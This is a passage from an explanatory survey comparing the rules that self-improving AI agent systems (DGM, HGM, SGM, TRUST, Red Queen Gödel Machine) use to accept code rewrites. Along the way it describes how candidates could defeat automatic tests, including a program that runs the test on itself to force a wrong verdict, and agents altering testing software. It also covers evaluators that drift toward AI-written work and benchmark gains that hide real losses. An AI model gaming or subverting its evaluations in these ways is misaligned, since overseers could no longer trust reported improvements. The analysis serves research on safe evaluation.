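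A second set of experiments used artificial changes with known effects. Ordinary 5% tests accepted at least one useless change in 3.4% to 4.0% of runs, compared with 0.15% to 0.20% for SGM. But almost all the mistakes SGM avoided involved accepting changes with no effect, which do little damage. In one setting, SGM accepted 5.03 useful changes per run, while the ordinary tests accepted 5.36 with fewer evaluations. SGM's final results were worse than those of the ordinary tests in all four settings.

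Small improvements are affected most. A change with a modest benefit had a 28.7% chance of passing at the 5% level, but only a 4.6% chance at the stricter level allowed for the tenth test. Even the best possible test could not have raised that above 14.6% with the same 512 observations. Wu and colleagues also prove that if there is a fixed limit on how strongly any one test can favour a real improvement over a useless change, the expected number of acceptances is finite, even if the machine runs forever. To keep improving forever under such a budget, a machine would need stronger and stronger evidence, or a justified way to share evidence between tests.

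A less strict rule limits the share of accepted changes that are bad, rather than the chance of accepting any bad change. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) uses this rule in a system called TRUST. One bad change is a smaller share of the total when a machine has accepted many, so the next test is easier to pass after an acceptance than after a rejection. TRUST can also tolerate a small loss, and it uses a language model to give promising candidates a larger allowance.

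Gao and colleagues compared TRUST with a "greedy" rule that accepts any candidate with a higher score on a fixed set of validation tasks. In tests on question answering and programming, an average of 45.6% of the changes accepted by the greedy rule made the agent worse, compared with 2.8% for TRUST. TRUST also finished with higher scores than earlier statistical rules, including SGM's. However, it reuses validation tasks, and later candidates may suit those tasks because earlier results influenced their design. The user has to set a correction for this effect, and TRUST's guarantee fails if the correction is too small.

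The DGM's archive limits the effect of one lucky result, but early scores can still mislead. In HGM's parallel runs, easy tasks finished sooner, so many agents passed their first ten tests and their success rates then dropped quickly.

Luck also affects comparisons between whole systems. Darzi and colleagues repeated each of their searches 12 times. In one comparison, their method of choosing edits beat HGM's by 1.9 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.9 to 4.7, so the two methods may be equally good. Scores from HGM's selection method had standard deviations of 2.4 to 4.7 points across runs. Wang and colleagues report a single score for each system on a different benchmark, and HGM's lead of 3.4 points over the DGM there falls within that range of standard deviations.

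### High scores on the wrong test

Even a real improvement on a benchmark may help little on other tasks. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, used HGM to improve an agent on Polyglot, then tested the improved agent on samples of tasks from two other programming benchmarks. They did the same with their own system, the Mendel Gödel Machine. Its editor works from one agent's attempts at several tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task, instead of one failed attempt.

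| Benchmark | First agent | After HGM | After the Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot, used for the search | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

HGM's 27-point gain on Polyglot barely carried over to the other two benchmarks. The small drop on SWE-bench Pro could be chance, since Liu and colleagues used small samples and few runs. The Mendel Gödel Machine's gains did carry over, so evolved agents are not necessarily narrow. But Polyglot scores alone would not have shown how much of either system's gain was general.

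Some kinds of work, such as writing research papers, have no benchmark like the tests a computer can run on a program. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves its evaluators along with its agents. In each period of the search, a frozen evaluator judges the agents while the system develops possible replacements for that evaluator. At the end of the period, a new evaluator takes over only if a cautious estimate of its accuracy is higher than the old one's on a fixed set of examples, such as human decisions to accept or reject papers. The system then erases all scores that depended on the old evaluator, because they are not comparable with the new evaluator's scores.

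The fixed examples limit how much worse the evaluator can become. If every estimate of accuracy is within η of the true value and the system picks the evaluator with the highest estimate, the new evaluator's accuracy is at most 2η below the old one's. With η at 2 percentage points, the system could at worst replace an evaluator that is right 80% of the time with one that is right 76% of the time. The limit applies to accuracy on the fixed examples, so its usefulness depends on the quality of the human judgements in them.

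Iacob and colleagues compared the system with a combination of HGM and hyperagents whose evaluators never changed. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, they added an evolving code reviewer to the benchmark's tests. The best agent solved 82.1% of tasks that the search had not used, compared with 75.0% for the version with fixed evaluators. On Polyglot, the lead was smaller, at 71.7% to 69.9%.

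Four AI reviewers judged the results for paper writing. When the searches used similar amounts of computation, the reviewers accepted an average of 38.8% of the papers from the new system's writer and 21.8% of those from the fixed version's. A longer search raised the new system's average to 40.5%. But the reviewers disagreed widely, with one accepting 5% of that writer's papers and another accepting 86%. The new system's papers satisfied the AI reviewers more often, but no human reviewers read them, and they may not be better papers.

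The experiment also revealed a bias toward AI-written papers, which a reviewer that had evolved without replacement accepted 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues therefore collected AI-written papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds of paper at similar rates and agreed with 80% of the human decisions, somewhat fewer than the earlier one did. This corrects the bias only if the AI-written papers were no better than the human-written ones, which the human decisions cannot establish because they do not cover the AI-written papers.

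### Limits on any automatic test

Moser and colleagues' first theorem shows that no automatic test can accept every real improvement and reject everything else, because a candidate can run the test on its own code and make its verdict wrong. Their other results cover several ways around this limit.

A weaker requirement is that a search program find one improvement in a list of proposals whenever the list contains one. The program may read the code that generates the list. Moser and colleagues' second theorem shows that no program can meet this requirement either. Suppose the current program scores 0. The first proposal, q, runs the search program on this same list, then prints 0 if the search picks q and 1 otherwise. Printing 1 earns a score of 1, and every other proposal is a copy of the current program. If the search picks q, then q scores 0 and is not an improvement. If it does not pick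 q, then q scores 1 and the search has missed the only improvement.

Random choices in the test do not help. If a test flipped coins and gave the wrong verdict at most a third of the time on any candidate, a second program could simulate every possible sequence of coin flips and take the majority verdict, which would always be right. The first theorem rules out such a program. Keeping the test's code secret makes it harder to construct a candidate like q, but such candidates still exist, and the test's acceptances and rejections can gradually reveal how it works.

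The theorems rule out only a test that both never accepts a bad change and never misses a good one. A test can meet the first requirement alone by rejecting every change, or the second alone by accepting every change. The theorems also do not cover decisions that involve a human.

The third theorem shows that a search program can have both guarantees by running every proposal, if there are limits on the number of proposals, the time for generating each one and the running time that counts towards the score. The trick with q no longer works in this bounded case, because q would have to run the whole search inside itself, and the search takes longer than q's time limit. The DGM's experiments are also bounded, with timed tests and a limited number of new agents.

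However, the third theorem guarantees only a higher score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of rewrites in which each one raises this score but lowers the true score. Suppose there are six tasks, and the benchmark counts only answers that arrive in time. The first program solves all six, but too slowly. Each rewrite lets the program solve one more task in time but makes it fail another completely.

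| Rewrites accepted | Right and in time | Right but too slow | Wrong | Benchmark score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With 2k tasks, the benchmark score rises from 0 to k while the true score falls from 2k to k, even though no program in the series behaves deceptively on the test. More data would not prevent this, because the gain on the benchmark is real and an SGM with enough tests would accept every step.

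The proof constructs one such series and doesn't estimate how common such series are in practice. This kind of loss is also easy to detect by retesting from time to time with a longer time limit, as Moser and colleagues recommend. The retest would show that the first program had been solving all six tasks. It would not reveal losses that the benchmark misses for other reasons, such as unsafe behaviour that no task checks for.

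### Acceptance rules compared

The rules below decide whether a system keeps a rewrite, builds on it or, in the Red Queen Gödel Machine, replaces an evaluator.

| Rule | What it guarantees | Main assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of the target theorem (Gödel machine) | Switching now has higher utility than continuing to search | The axioms are sound and the utility function expresses what people want | The machine spends time on proofs and misses improvements it cannot prove |
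| Faster reward after the change (success-story algorithm) | At each checkpoint, rewards have come faster since each surviving change | The change caused the faster rewards | The machine has to live with a change before it can judge it |
| Higher score on fixed validation tasks (greedy rule) | A higher score on those tasks only | The difference is not luck | Many harmful changes may pass, 45.6% of those accepted in one set of experiments |
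| The agent runs and can edit code, and its score affects its chance of becoming a parent (DGM) | None | Good coders produce good descendants | Each new agent needs many tests |
| High scores across the clade (HGM) | None in practice; the true CMP would reproduce a Gödel machine's choices in a simplified setting | Existing descendants' results predict those of future ones | The system must create and test descendants before it can judge an agent well |
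| A statistical test within a total error budget (SGM) | A limit, such as 5%, on the chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement | Each test is valid for its candidate, and agents cannot alter the testing software | More tests, and many missed improvements when the gains are small |
| A statistical test that limits the share of bad changes (TRUST) | A limit on the expected share of unacceptable changes among those accepted | The correction for reused tasks is large enough | Some bad changes get through |
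| Higher accuracy on fixed examples (Red Queen Gödel Machine, for evaluators) | A new evaluator is at most 2η less accurate than the old one on those examples | Every accuracy estimate is within η, and the examples represent good judgement | The system discards old scores and has to judge earlier work again |
| Running every proposal within fixed limits (bounded search) | It finds a higher bounded score if any proposal has one | The bounded score reflects true quality | It may have to run every proposal, and true quality can fall |
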